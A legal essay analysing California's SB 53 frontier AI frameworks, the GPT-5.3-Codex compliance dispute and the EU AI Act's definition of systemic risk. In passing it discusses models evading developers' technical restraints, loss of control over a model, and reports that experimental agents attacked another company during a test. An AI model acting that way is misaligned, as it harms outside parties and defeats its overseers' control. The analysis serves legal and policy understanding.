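A large developer can break SB 53 without causing any of the harms that the Act defines, because it must also follow safety rules that it writes for itself. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the developer must "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the company chooses and the precautions it decides to take when a model reaches one. Ziosi calls this approach "trust but verify", because companies design their own practices and public bodies check what they claim.

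A developer that fails to comply with its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The Act does not specify how to count violations, so a company that leaves out a promised safeguard for 60 days may have committed one violation or 60.

The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they comply with their frameworks. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith does not cover conduct, so a company that leaves out a safeguard because it honestly misread its own framework cannot use it as a defence. A judge could still impose a smaller penalty because the mistake was honest.

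The statutory definition of catastrophic risk still controls what a framework must cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, adopted for SB 53 in May 2026, mentions risks of more than 50 fatalities, while the Act also counts serious injuries. A court would use the Act's definition to decide whether the framework covers enough, and the framework's wording to decide whether OpenAI did what it promised.

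### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute over such a promise began in February 2026, when OpenAI released a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The model's safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), treated it as the company's first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that the "High" rating required safeguards OpenAI had not applied.

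The disputed clause is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The row for High cybersecurity capability describes what such a model can do, the risks, and the precautions. One precaution is "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against harm that the model causes on its own, not against malicious users.

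The Midas Project reads a High rating as enough to require the safeguards, because the list of precautions contains no further condition. OpenAI relied on the column next to that list, which describes the danger that a model could get around OpenAI's technical restraints "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said the safeguards were needed only when a model had both abilities. It called the wording "ambiguous" in the system card and promised to make the intended meaning clearer in later versions.

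In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI's reading has some support in the rest of the document. The heading above the precautions uses the word "guidelines", and under the framework, staff are to choose safeguards by first identifying how a risk could arise in a particular deployment. If a model cannot act alone for long, a safeguard against that may be pointless.

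The Midas Project still has the better reading. The entry on misalignment safeguards begins with "Require" and doesn't repeat the autonomy condition, which is in an adjacent column. The framework also lists a model's lack of autonomous capability as one of the claims OpenAI can make to show that it has dealt with misalignment. This suggests that OpenAI must assess autonomy as part of the safeguards work, rather than skip that work when it believes the model isn't autonomous. A second table calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report whenever a model has High capability in any tracked category. But that entry is a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could argue that it applies only to models with that ability.

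An outsider also interpreted the clause before anyone had a stake in it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, summarised the clause as requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment of models with High cybersecurity capability, and added the word "probably". The post supports the Midas Project's reading but also shows that a careful reader had doubts.

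OpenAI could lose even on its own reading if the model did have long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for such autonomy. The model succeeded in 80 percent of a set of simulated network attacks, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently, because it assumed the model had High cybersecurity capability when it could not rule that out, but did not do the same for autonomy.

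A violation would be much easier to prove on the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI concedes in the system card that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a safeguards report on that use. The state would still have to show that the model was above SB 53's computing threshold, that the internal deployment was large-scale, and that the *Preparedness Framework* was OpenAI's SB 53 framework at the time. The last point is probably the easiest to show, because OpenAI needed a framework from 1 January and reportedly answered the allegation by disputing what the *Preparedness Framework* meant, not whether the law made it binding.

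No authority appears to have brought a case over GPT-5.3-Codex by 5 December 2026. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, but only general monitoring of whether AI companies follow California law. The state's November lawsuit is also about that attack.

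### Whose meaning would govern

If the case did reach court, OpenAI would want the judge to interpret the framework as OpenAI meant it. But contract law gives little weight to a meaning that one side kept to itself. Under California's Civil Code, judges must look for the parties' shared intention, in the written words if possible. They must read an ambiguous promise in the sense in which the person making it believed the other side understood it. OpenAI's intention in April 2025 would therefore matter only so far as readers could have known about it. Contract law is an imperfect model here, though, because nobody negotiated the framework with OpenAI or agreed to it.

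Under another rule, which comes from contract law, courts read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. They often apply the rule to insurance policies, which the insurer writes and the customer can only accept or refuse. In *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court called it a last resort, for use only when the ordinary methods of interpretation have failed. The rule suits SB 53 in that the developer alone chooses the words of its framework and can change them at any time. But courts often resolve doubts about a penalty in favour of the defendant, here the developer. The state could answer that the legislature told courts to construe SB 53 liberally, though that instruction applies to the Act, not to a company's framework.

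Under consumer-protection law, a statement means what a reasonable member of its audience would understand it to mean. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy on deception, a seller whose claim conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers, one of them false, is liable for the false one. OpenAI would fare poorly under that test because it conceded that its wording "could give the impression" that a High rating was enough. California is already using this body of law against the company. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, and the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public of "constant oversight" during its experimental tests.

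Securities law also takes the audience's point of view, but it treats opinions differently from statements of fact. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful, and the federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about the basis for it that a reasonable investor would expect to hear, for example that the company's own lawyers disagreed.

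OpenAI's statement that it was "confident" of complying with SB 53 is an opinion of the same kind. The good-faith exception would probably protect the statement, because the company had disclosed both how it read the clause and how weak its autonomy tests were. OpenAI could therefore defeat a charge of misleading the public and still lose on the charge of not complying with its framework.

To decide whether a company complied with its framework, a court would probably ask how a competent outside reader would have understood the framework's requirements. The legislature made companies publish their frameworks so that the public and the government could see how they manage risk, and neither can see that if a framework means whatever its author privately intended. Federal rules similarly require a gas pipeline operator to prepare a manual of written procedures and follow it. That requirement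 would achieve little if the operator could later rely on a procedure it had in mind but never wrote down.

Under this approach, the company's own definitions would still matter, because an outside reader would see that the framework gives "High" a special meaning. If the two readings remained evenly balanced, a court would be somewhat more likely than not to decide against the drafter. It is much more certain that OpenAI's private intention would not control.

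### Clarifying a promise afterwards

OpenAI's explanation in the system card would not bind a court. Even a government agency gets only limited deference when it interprets its own regulation. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges should defer only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the agency's reading is reasonable, official and considered. A reading the agency adopted for convenience in a lawsuit does not qualify. A company facing a penalty has a weaker claim to deference than an agency that Congress authorized to write the rules.

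OpenAI published the note before the Midas Project made its allegation public, which helps the company a little. But the note came almost ten months after the framework, in the same document that announced the High rating.

SB 53 also requires a large developer that makes a material modification to its framework to publish the modified version, with a justification, within 30 days. If OpenAI's note only explained the old wording, a court would still have to interpret that wording for itself. If the note changed the requirement, OpenAI had until 7 March to publish a modified framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, reported in September that the company had not updated the *Preparedness Framework* since April 2025.

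### From "require" to "appropriate"

OpenAI instead published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and named it as its framework under SB 53. The *Preparedness Framework* remains company policy. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document "watered-down", and the wording of the two documents largely supports that description.

| Subject | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
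|---|---|---|
| Misalignment safeguards for a model with High cybersecurity capability | "Require" them for large-scale internal deployment | "Appropriate safety mitigations" for any systemic risk |
| The most dangerous capabilities | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not deploy if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |
| Outside experts | Will work with them if a release warrants it and they are available | "May solicit and obtain input" |

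A court could enforce much less of the newer text. Many different precautions could be "appropriate", and a company that "may" consult experts has not promised to do so. A serious objection to reading frameworks strictly against their drafters is that a developer can respond by promising less. SB 53 does little to prevent that, because it requires a company to describe its approach but sets no minimum level of safety.

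The looser document has already led to a second dispute. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a September analysis in which the Midas Project found that OpenAI had published no risk tiers, the framework's levels of danger, for three releases since May, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied. The framework says the company uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so the missing tiers alone may not be a violation.

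The Midas Project has a better argument about loss of control. OpenAI wrote, without any such qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from that risk. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. OpenAI therefore had to publish a summary if it made the estimate for Astra, and if it made no estimate, it failed to do what its framework describes. OpenAI's best answer would be that its system cards covered the risk under other headings.

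The framework could also hurt OpenAI in a case about the statutory phrase "loss of control". It describes the risk as an inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", so OpenAI could hardly argue that a developer keeps control just by having an off switch. The definition is weak evidence of what legislators meant because it came after SB 53, but a judge would expect the company to explain why its own usage was wrong.

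### "Observed or expected"

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, meaning a large speed-up in AI development that comes from AI itself. The threshold applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected, so an expected speed-up is enough. In November 2026, in an amended S-1, the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

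If the policy had covered only observed effects, Anthropic could have said on the same evidence that it had not met the threshold. Any dispute would have been about how to measure the work of existing models. A forecast would also have been insufficient if the policy had required effects to be both observed and expected. The actual wording requires the company to act before the speed-up arrives, which is useful if the danger could grow faster than anyone can measure it.

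The word "expected" creates a different problem, because the company's own forecasts determine when the threshold applies. Suppose a developer's research staff predict in June that the next model will double the pace of their work, but management does not declare the threshold met until November. Under a test of observed effects, the developer has done nothing wrong. Under Anthropic's wording, an outside reader would probably say that in June the developer already expected the speed-up. A court would look at the forecasts and who relied on them, and the developer could argue that a few researchers' predictions were not the company's expectation. The policy would be easier to enforce if it specified how likely the speed-up must be and how soon.

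SB 53's duty to comply may not cover this threshold. The duty applies only to the framework that a developer publishes under the Act, and a company can keep a separate policy, as OpenAI does with the *Preparedness Framework*. If Anthropic's threshold appears only in such a policy, the state could not penalise the company merely for ignoring it. But the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, wherever it appears. A company that forecast a speed-up but publicly denied expecting one could violate that ban, and if the denial was in an S-1, investors could also sue.

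## Systemic risk in European and American law

In its newer framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" for any systemic risk, a term that appears in the EU AI Act but not in SB 53. The Act sets no number of deaths or dollars for systemic risk, so European judges will have more to decide than a California judge applying SB 53's threshold of 50 people, and they will use a different method.

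### How EU judges read a statute

The AI Act has 24 official language versions, all equally authentic, so a company that relies on a phrase in the English text has to check whether the other versions support it. In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court of Justice told judges to compare the language versions, read each provision in context and consider the aims of EU law. It added that EU law has its own terminology. Unless a provision refers to national law for a term's meaning, the term normally has a single "autonomous" meaning throughout the Union, so a German judge could not give "systemic risk" whatever sense it has in German banking law.

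A pending case about Facebook illustrates the method. In February 2015, Facebook's registration page displayed the words "Facebook is and remains free". A German consumer association sued, arguing that users paid with their personal data. An EU directive forbids traders to describe a product as free if consumers have to pay for it, and the German courts took "pay" to mean paying money.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026) summarises the opinion of Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the judges but does not bind them. Medina thinks users pay if they must let the company use their data commercially. She reasons that the directive's wording does not necessarily limit payment to money, and that judges must interpret its different language versions in light of its context and aims. Other EU laws treat data as something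 consumers give in exchange for digital services. Some of those laws came after the 2015 web page, so they cannot change what the directive meant, but Medina uses them to illustrate how the EU legislature thinks about such deals.

An American judge could well have decided the case on the ordinary meaning of "free". European judges consider a law's purpose and related laws from the start, so a judge reading "systemic risk" in the AI Act will look at what the term means in the EU's other digital laws.

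EU judges also rely heavily on the recitals in a law's preamble. A recital can settle a doubt about what an article means but cannot override the article, as the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998). This limit matters for the AI Act because one of its recitals describes systemic risk more broadly than the definition does.

### Guidelines and the Code of Practice

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models do not bind the courts. In its judgment on Amazon's online store, the General Court (2025) dismissed an argument based on a Commission policy paper partly because the paper came from the Commission alone and was not binding.

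Guidelines restrict the Commission itself. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its own published rules of conduct without reasons compatible with principles such as equal treatment. A provider that relied on the guidelines would therefore have a good defence to a fine. Providers could still ask a court for a different reading if they disagreed with the guidelines.

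The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Under Article 55 of the Act, a provider can rely on such a code to show that it meets its duties on systemic risk until the EU has harmonised technical standards. A provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission can give a code general validity across the EU, but that would not let the Code change a definition in the Act.

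The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and OpenAI later used almost the same words in its framework. A court would probably treat the list as useful evidence of what specialists think the Act covers. That evidence is limited because the Code came a year after the Act and its drafters consulted the companies it regulates.

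### Taking the definition apart

Article 3(65) of the Act, as reproduced on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on fundamental rights, safety, public health, public security or "society as a whole". It must also be a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

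The English text leaves some doubt about what "or" separates. A provider would read it as separating two causes of market impact, so that every systemic risk requires a significant impact on the market. The Commission could try to read the negative effects as an alternative to market impact, so that harm to public health alone would be enough.

The German version favours the provider. It joins the link to high-impact capabilities and the impact on the market with "und" ("and"), and it presents reach and negative effects as two possible causes of that impact. The Code of Practice supports the same reading, because it treats the link to high-impact capabilities, the significant market impact and the ability to propagate as essential characteristics.

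| Part of the definition | Required or alternative? | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Required | The risk comes from abilities near the frontier, or grows markedly with them |
| Significant impact on the Union market | Required | Any very large harm within the EU will normally qualify |
| Because of reach | One of two possible causes | How many people and businesses use the models |
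| Because of negative effects | The other possible cause; harm to one listed interest is enough | Effects that a competent provider would anticipate |
| Can be propagated at scale across the value chain | Required | The harm could spread widely; it need not have done so |

The EU AI Act separately defines **high-impact capabilities** as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A court would very probably read this to include the leading group of models, because the definition refers to "models" in the plural, although "match or exceed" taken literally could exclude every model except the current leader. The standard rises as models improve. The European Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time". On that reading, a model could leave the category because its rivals had overtaken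 it, even though it was as dangerous as before.

The word "specific" is harder to interpret. A court would probably ask whether advanced capabilities make the risk substantially greater. A model that can hold a million persuasive, individually tailored conversations might meet that test, but one that repeats an old slur would not. A provider might argue for a narrower reading, in which a risk is specific to frontier capabilities only if weaker models do not create it at all. That reading would exclude racist posts and false news stories, which small models can already write. But Recital 110 gives the dissemination of illegal, false or discriminatory content as an example of systemic risk, and states that systemic risks increase with capability and reach.

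The market condition will seldom exclude a serious harm. The EU adopted the Act largely under its power to regulate the internal market, which probably explains why the definition mentions the market. An epidemic or a long power cut would injure people and also disrupt trade between member states. A provider would very probably lose if it argued that a biological attack had no significant market impact.

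"Reasonably foreseeable" calls for the same kind of objective judgment as "foreseeable" in SB 53. The EU text is clearer about how likely a harm must be. The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online guide to the Act, defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity". A European judge therefore need not borrow from securities law, as a California judge may have to with *Basic*, before weighing a small chance of a huge disaster.

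The condition on propagation could cause more disputes. In AI, the value chain runs from the company that trains a model to the businesses that build products on it and then to their customers. A security flaw in a model can spread along that chain into thousands of products. But one user may get a recipe for nerve gas from the model and harm people who have never used an AI product, and a provider could argue that such an attack does not spread across the value chain.

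The argument would probably fail, because Recital 110 includes chemical and biological risks and mentions a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. Excluding them would leave out some of the main dangers the legislature had in mind. A court would more likely hold that a risk can propagate if many people could obtain the dangerous capability through the model or products built on it.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so it may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. This exclusion would help a developer whose experimental agents attacked another company during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. If the facts supported it, the Commission might answer that the agents ran on a version of a model that was already on the market.

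### From a risk to a classified model

Article 3(65) defines a risk, while Article 51 decides which models have it. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 51* offers two alternative routes:

1. The model has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators assess with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations.
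2. The Commission designates the model because it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those under the other route. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

In the second route, the Commission must apply the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission must also update the thresholds when technology changes. It does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that, unlike guidelines, binds courts.

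Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, but the presumption isn't conclusive, and a provider can challenge it by proving low capability. Suppose a company trains a model inefficiently with 2 × 10^25 operations, and the model scores far below the leading models on every major benchmark. The company can argue that the model has no high-impact capabilities because it doesn't match the most advanced models. This argument is strong if the tests are good.

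Proving low risk is harder, but the text appears to allow it. *Article 52* lets a provider offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, "although it meets" the requirement of high-impact capabilities, exceptionally presents no systemic risks. This wording makes most sense if a provider can concede that its model is very capable and still argue that it poses no systemic risk.

A court would probably let a provider argue that its model poses low risk, because a recital cannot remove an argument that an article gives to providers. The Commission would point to *Recital 111*, under which systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", and argue that a highly capable model therefore poses systemic risk by definition. Even if the court rejected that reading, the provider would have to show that the low risk comes from the model's "specific characteristics".

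That condition probably prevents most providers from making the argument they would like to make, that their safeguards are good. Filters and monitoring are features of a service, and the provider can switch them off. The Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to reduce that risk. If successful safeguards took a model out of the category, the provider would no longer have a legal duty to maintain them. The best candidate for an exception would be a model that excels at a wide range of tasks but demonstrably has no ability in biology, hacking, manipulation or acting alone. Few frontier models are likely to fit that description.

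The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms, has a similarly worded rule. It presumes that a company above certain thresholds is a "gatekeeper", and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, tried to rebut that presumption. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that ByteDance wanted mere doubts to be enough, but that Advocate General Biondi advised the Court of Justice in October 2026 to require a "high degree of plausibility". The company's arguments would have to be genuinely compelling and have no easily identifiable weaknesses.

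An AI provider would probably face at least as hard a task as a company under the Digital Markets Act. That company has to call the presumption into question, and the Commission then investigates further, whereas Article 52 requires arguments that "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk. On the other hand, Article 52 omits the Digital Markets Act's word "manifestly". Biondi's opinion is also only advice, and the Court of Justice has not ruled.

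Timing also makes rebuttal harder. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the requirement, or of learning that it will, and presents its arguments with the notification. According to Schrepel, Biondi would not let companies add rebuttal evidence later under the Digital Markets Act. If EU judges took the same view of the AI Act, a developer that expected to cross 10^25 operations halfway through training would have to make its case before it had a finished model to test.

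### Amazon's argument that a shop is not a system

The closest thing to a ruling on "systemic risk" comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists the risks, which include illegal content, harm to fundamental rights and effects on elections and public health.

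In April 2023 the Commission designated Amazon Store as a very large platform. Amazon agreed that it had more than 45 million users, but in Case T-367/23 it asked the General Court to annul the designation. It argued that the law breached several fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, by imposing costly duties on marketplaces that posed no systemic risk.

Amazon argued in part that online marketplaces could not pose "systemic" risk because they did not form a system. Banks belong to a global financial system because their businesses are interconnected, it said, but marketplaces do not depend on one another, so trouble at one would not spread to the rest.

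The General Court rejected this argument in one paragraph on 19 November 2025. It held that the Digital Services Act aims to reduce risks to society as a whole, meaning those that "could affect a significant part of the population" of the EU, rather than risks that marketplaces pose as parts of a system. Marketplaces could therefore pose systemic risks even if each was independent of the others.

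Amazon also argued that the advertisements and customer comments on its site were mostly about products, so the site had little to do with elections, health or human dignity. The judges cited Amazon's own advertising rules as evidence against this. The rules banned political campaigning, religious advocacy, discriminatory content and even pictures of children cycling without helmets. Amazon would have had little reason to ban such content if advertisements on its site could not include it.

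Amazon also claimed that illegal goods were more common on small sites because large ones guarded their reputations more carefully. The judges answered that even a proven record of effective checks would not rule out exposing many people to illegal content in future. More users also meant more people who could buy a dangerous product. This reasoning would hurt an AI provider that tried to rebut the presumption by pointing to several years without an accident.

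The General Court dismissed the whole action, but it asked only whether the EU legislature's choice was "manifestly inappropriate", because the legislature has broad discretion over economic and social policy. It did not find that Amazon Store in particular was dangerous. The court's statement about what makes a risk systemic is more useful for the AI Act, because in making it the judges interpreted the law's aim and did not rely on the legislature's discretion.

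### Palumbo and Stanescu on the financial analogy

Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment separates digital systemic risk from financial systemic risk. In finance, the term usually refers to a failure that spreads. Suppose a bank collapses owing €6 billion to a second bank, which has only €5 billion of capital to absorb losses. The second bank also fails, and its creditors lose money. Losses can also spread between institutions that owe each other nothing. If a failing company quickly sells the bonds it holds, their price falls, and everyone else who holds the same bonds loses money.

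In *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, Palumbo reads the Amazon judgment as a break with the financial notion of systemic risk. "Systemic" could mean that a risk comes from an interconnected system or that its effects reach widely, and in his view the judges chose the second meaning. On this reading, connections between companies matter only because they can increase the scale of the harm. He notes that practitioners and scholars had also used the financial notion to interpret the AI Act.

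In *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, Stanescu (2026) replies that this goes too far. He accepts that a digital risk can be systemic without contagion between companies. But he thinks the judges rejected only Amazon's particular use of the analogy to financial supervision, and that the Digital Services Act still has a similar structure. Both regimes select the companies whose size makes them dangerous, require precautions before any harm occurs, and give public authorities wide discretion because the risks are complex and uncertain.

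Palumbo is right about what the term means, and Stanescu largely concedes this. Stanescu's comparison explains why EU judges may defer to the legislature over a costly system of supervision, but it doesn't help them decide whether a particular danger is systemic. Palumbo's point is more useful to a judge reading Article 3(65), who needs to know what the words cover.

They also disagree about whether the Digital Services Act's list of risks is complete. Palumbo infers from the judges' wording that it probably is. Stanescu answers that the judges discussed only the listed risks because only those were relevant to the case. His caution seems justified, since platforms' assessments must "include" the listed risks and nobody asked the judges whether there were others. The question matters less under the AI Act, whose list of protected interests includes "society as a whole" and so leaves little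 out.

Amazon's argument has somewhat more support in the AI Act than it had in the Digital Services Act, because Article 3(65) requires that the risk can propagate across the value chain, which sounds a little like contagion. But the risk spreads from a model to the products and people downstream of it, and the definition does not require one developer's failure to bring down another. A court would probably follow the Amazon judgment on the meaning of "systemic" and treat propagation as an extra condition.

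Recital 118 of the AI Act makes this more likely. It covers general-purpose models that are part of a very large platform. If the platform manages its risks under the Digital Services Act, the recital presumes that it has met the matching duties under the AI Act, unless the model creates significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover. The drafters therefore expected systemic risk under the two laws to overlap without being identical.

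### Zalando and legal certainty

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, brought a different challenge in Case T-348/23, arguing that the Digital Services Act breached the EU principle of legal certainty. That principle requires rules to be clear enough for people to foresee their effects, and it is the closest European counterpart to the American rule against vague laws.

The dispute was mainly about how to count Zalando's users. Zalando sells its own goods and lets other traders sell on its site, and it thought only the second business made it a platform. The Commission counted the users of both and reached 83.3 million, according to eucrim, a journal on European law. Zalando complained that the Act did not make the counting method clear. The legislature had provided for a delegated act on the method, but the Commission had never adopted one.

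The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation*, 2025). A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* reports that the judges did not think the missing delegated act made the duty to count users uncertain, and that they gave no weight to the more detailed counting rules in the Digital Markets Act. A law can therefore satisfy legal certainty even if the legislature has been more precise in another law.

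Zalando said after the judgment that its curated shop "does not present a 'systemic risk'" of spreading harmful content (quoted by Courthouse News). But its legal certainty argument concerned who the law covered, so a company that challenged the wording of Article 3(65) would raise a new question. A challenge to the 10^25 presumption would have little chance, since a developer can estimate its own computing more easily than a shop can count its visitors.

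A company that the Commission designated under the second route would have a better argument. The Commission considered similar qualitative criteria for the Digital Services Act but rejected them, partly because a case-by-case approach "could lead to legal uncertainty". The company could quote that warning, which the General Court repeated in the Amazon judgment. It would probably still lose, because EU judges accept broad terms if a careful business with professional advice can work out roughly what they require, and Annex XIII gives such a business quite detailed criteria.

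A third company lost in October 2026, when the General Court upheld the designation of the pornography site Stripchat, according to Baldari (2026), in *Il Tribunale UE conferma*. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists legal certainty among the judgment's subjects.

The Amazon and Zalando judgments are not final. Amazon has appealed in Case C-40/26 P and Zalando in Case C-724/25 P, and both appeals were still pending when Peers updated his list on 18 October 2026. Zalando's appeal has six grounds, including legal certainty, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026).

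The Commission has also appealed in Amazon's case, although it won. According to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026), the Commission thinks the judges should not have let Amazon challenge the legality of those provisions. If the Court of Justice agrees, it could end the case without discussing what "systemic" means. The judgment's paragraph on that question would then be much weaker authority, because it would answer an argument that Amazon had no right to raise.

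### MetLife and the American approach

American law has used the idea of systemic risk mainly in finance. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators. The Council can place a nonbank company under stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the country's financial stability.

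In December 2014 the Council designated MetLife, the largest American life insurer. It thought MetLife's collapse could spread trouble in the two ways economists usually describe. Companies that MetLife owed money to would lose money, and MetLife might have to sell assets so fast that their prices fell for everyone.

In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington, D.C. set aside the Council's designation of MetLife. The Council had promised in its guidance to consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but it assumed that MetLife was in distress and considered what would follow. Collyer reasoned that the Council could change its approach but had to acknowledge and explain the change.

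Collyer also found that the Council had not adequately assessed the consequences of MetLife failing. Under the Council's guidance, a threat to stability meant damage severe enough to hurt the broader economy. The Council had added up what other firms might have at stake if MetLife failed, without properly estimating how much they would lose or whether those losses would destabilise the market. She also held that the Council should have considered the cost of designation to MetLife. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in 2018, so no higher court decided whether she was right.

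The company won in *MetLife* and lost in *Amazon*, mainly because the judges reviewed different kinds of decision. Amazon challenged a rule that the legislature had written for every platform above a certain size. MetLife challenged an agency's prediction about one company, so the judge could examine the evidence for it.

The two routes in Article 51 differ in much the same way. A provider that crosses 10^25 operations is in a position like Amazon's because the legislature has already made the basic choice, while a provider that the Commission designates individually is more like MetLife. EU judges check the evidence for individual designations. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that in June 2026 the General Court annulled the gatekeeper designation of Facebook Marketplace because the Commission had not sufficiently established that Marketplace was an important gateway between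 businesses and customers. The Commission would therefore need good evidence about a particular model, though EU judges probably wouldn't require the cost calculation that Collyer demanded.

### A brilliant model with few users, and a mediocre one everywhere

Two hypothetical models show how the readings differ. Model A is as capable as the best models in the world. Its developer sells access to only 200 pharmaceutical laboratories, and tests show that the model could guide a competent biologist through making a dangerous virus. Model B is much less capable than the best models, and its training used 3 × 10^24 operations. But it is cheap, and 40,000 European businesses use it to answer questions from customers of banks, pharmacies and power companies.

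Under the AI Act, Model A qualifies through capability alone, so the Commission need not show that it has many users. The risk also fits Article 3(65), because the definition requires either reach or negative effects, and a virus could foreseeably harm public health. The developer would argue that a risk confined to 200 laboratories cannot propagate at scale across the value chain, as the definition also requires. A court would very probably answer that a thief or a careless employee at one laboratory would be enough to spread the harm at scale, and that the customer list is not a characteristic of the model.

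The Amazon judgment supports the same result because its test concerns how many people the risk could affect. For a shop, that number rises with the number of users, but one user of a biological model can endanger millions of people who don't use it.

Model B is the hardest case under the Act. Suppose a faulty update makes it give wrong drug doses to pharmacies in 20 countries on the same morning. The risk would clearly propagate across the value chain. But the model falls below the computing threshold and lacks high-impact capabilities, so the Commission would have to designate it on the basis of an equivalent "impact".

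The developer would answer that a systemic risk is defined as specific to high-impact capabilities, so Model B, which has none, cannot pose one. The Commission would reply that this reading would give the words "or an impact" in Article 51 no effect. *Recital 111* supports the Commission, since it treats a model as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Annex XIII also supports the Commission, because its presumption for models with 10,000 business users would otherwise add little.

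The Commission is somewhat more likely to win, because EU judges try to give every provision a practical effect and would read the definition together with Article 51. The developer still has a serious argument, since the definition conflicts with the recital and has greater legal force. The Commission would also have to prove that Model B's impact was equivalent to that of the most advanced models. A large number of users would not prove that by itself.

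The Commission might avoid the problem by using the Digital Services Act, under which size is enough for designation. In August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to Peers. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* likewise attributes the designation to size. But the Act covers online platforms and search engines, so it would not cover Model B merely because pharmacies had built it into their own software.

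### The likely European and American readings

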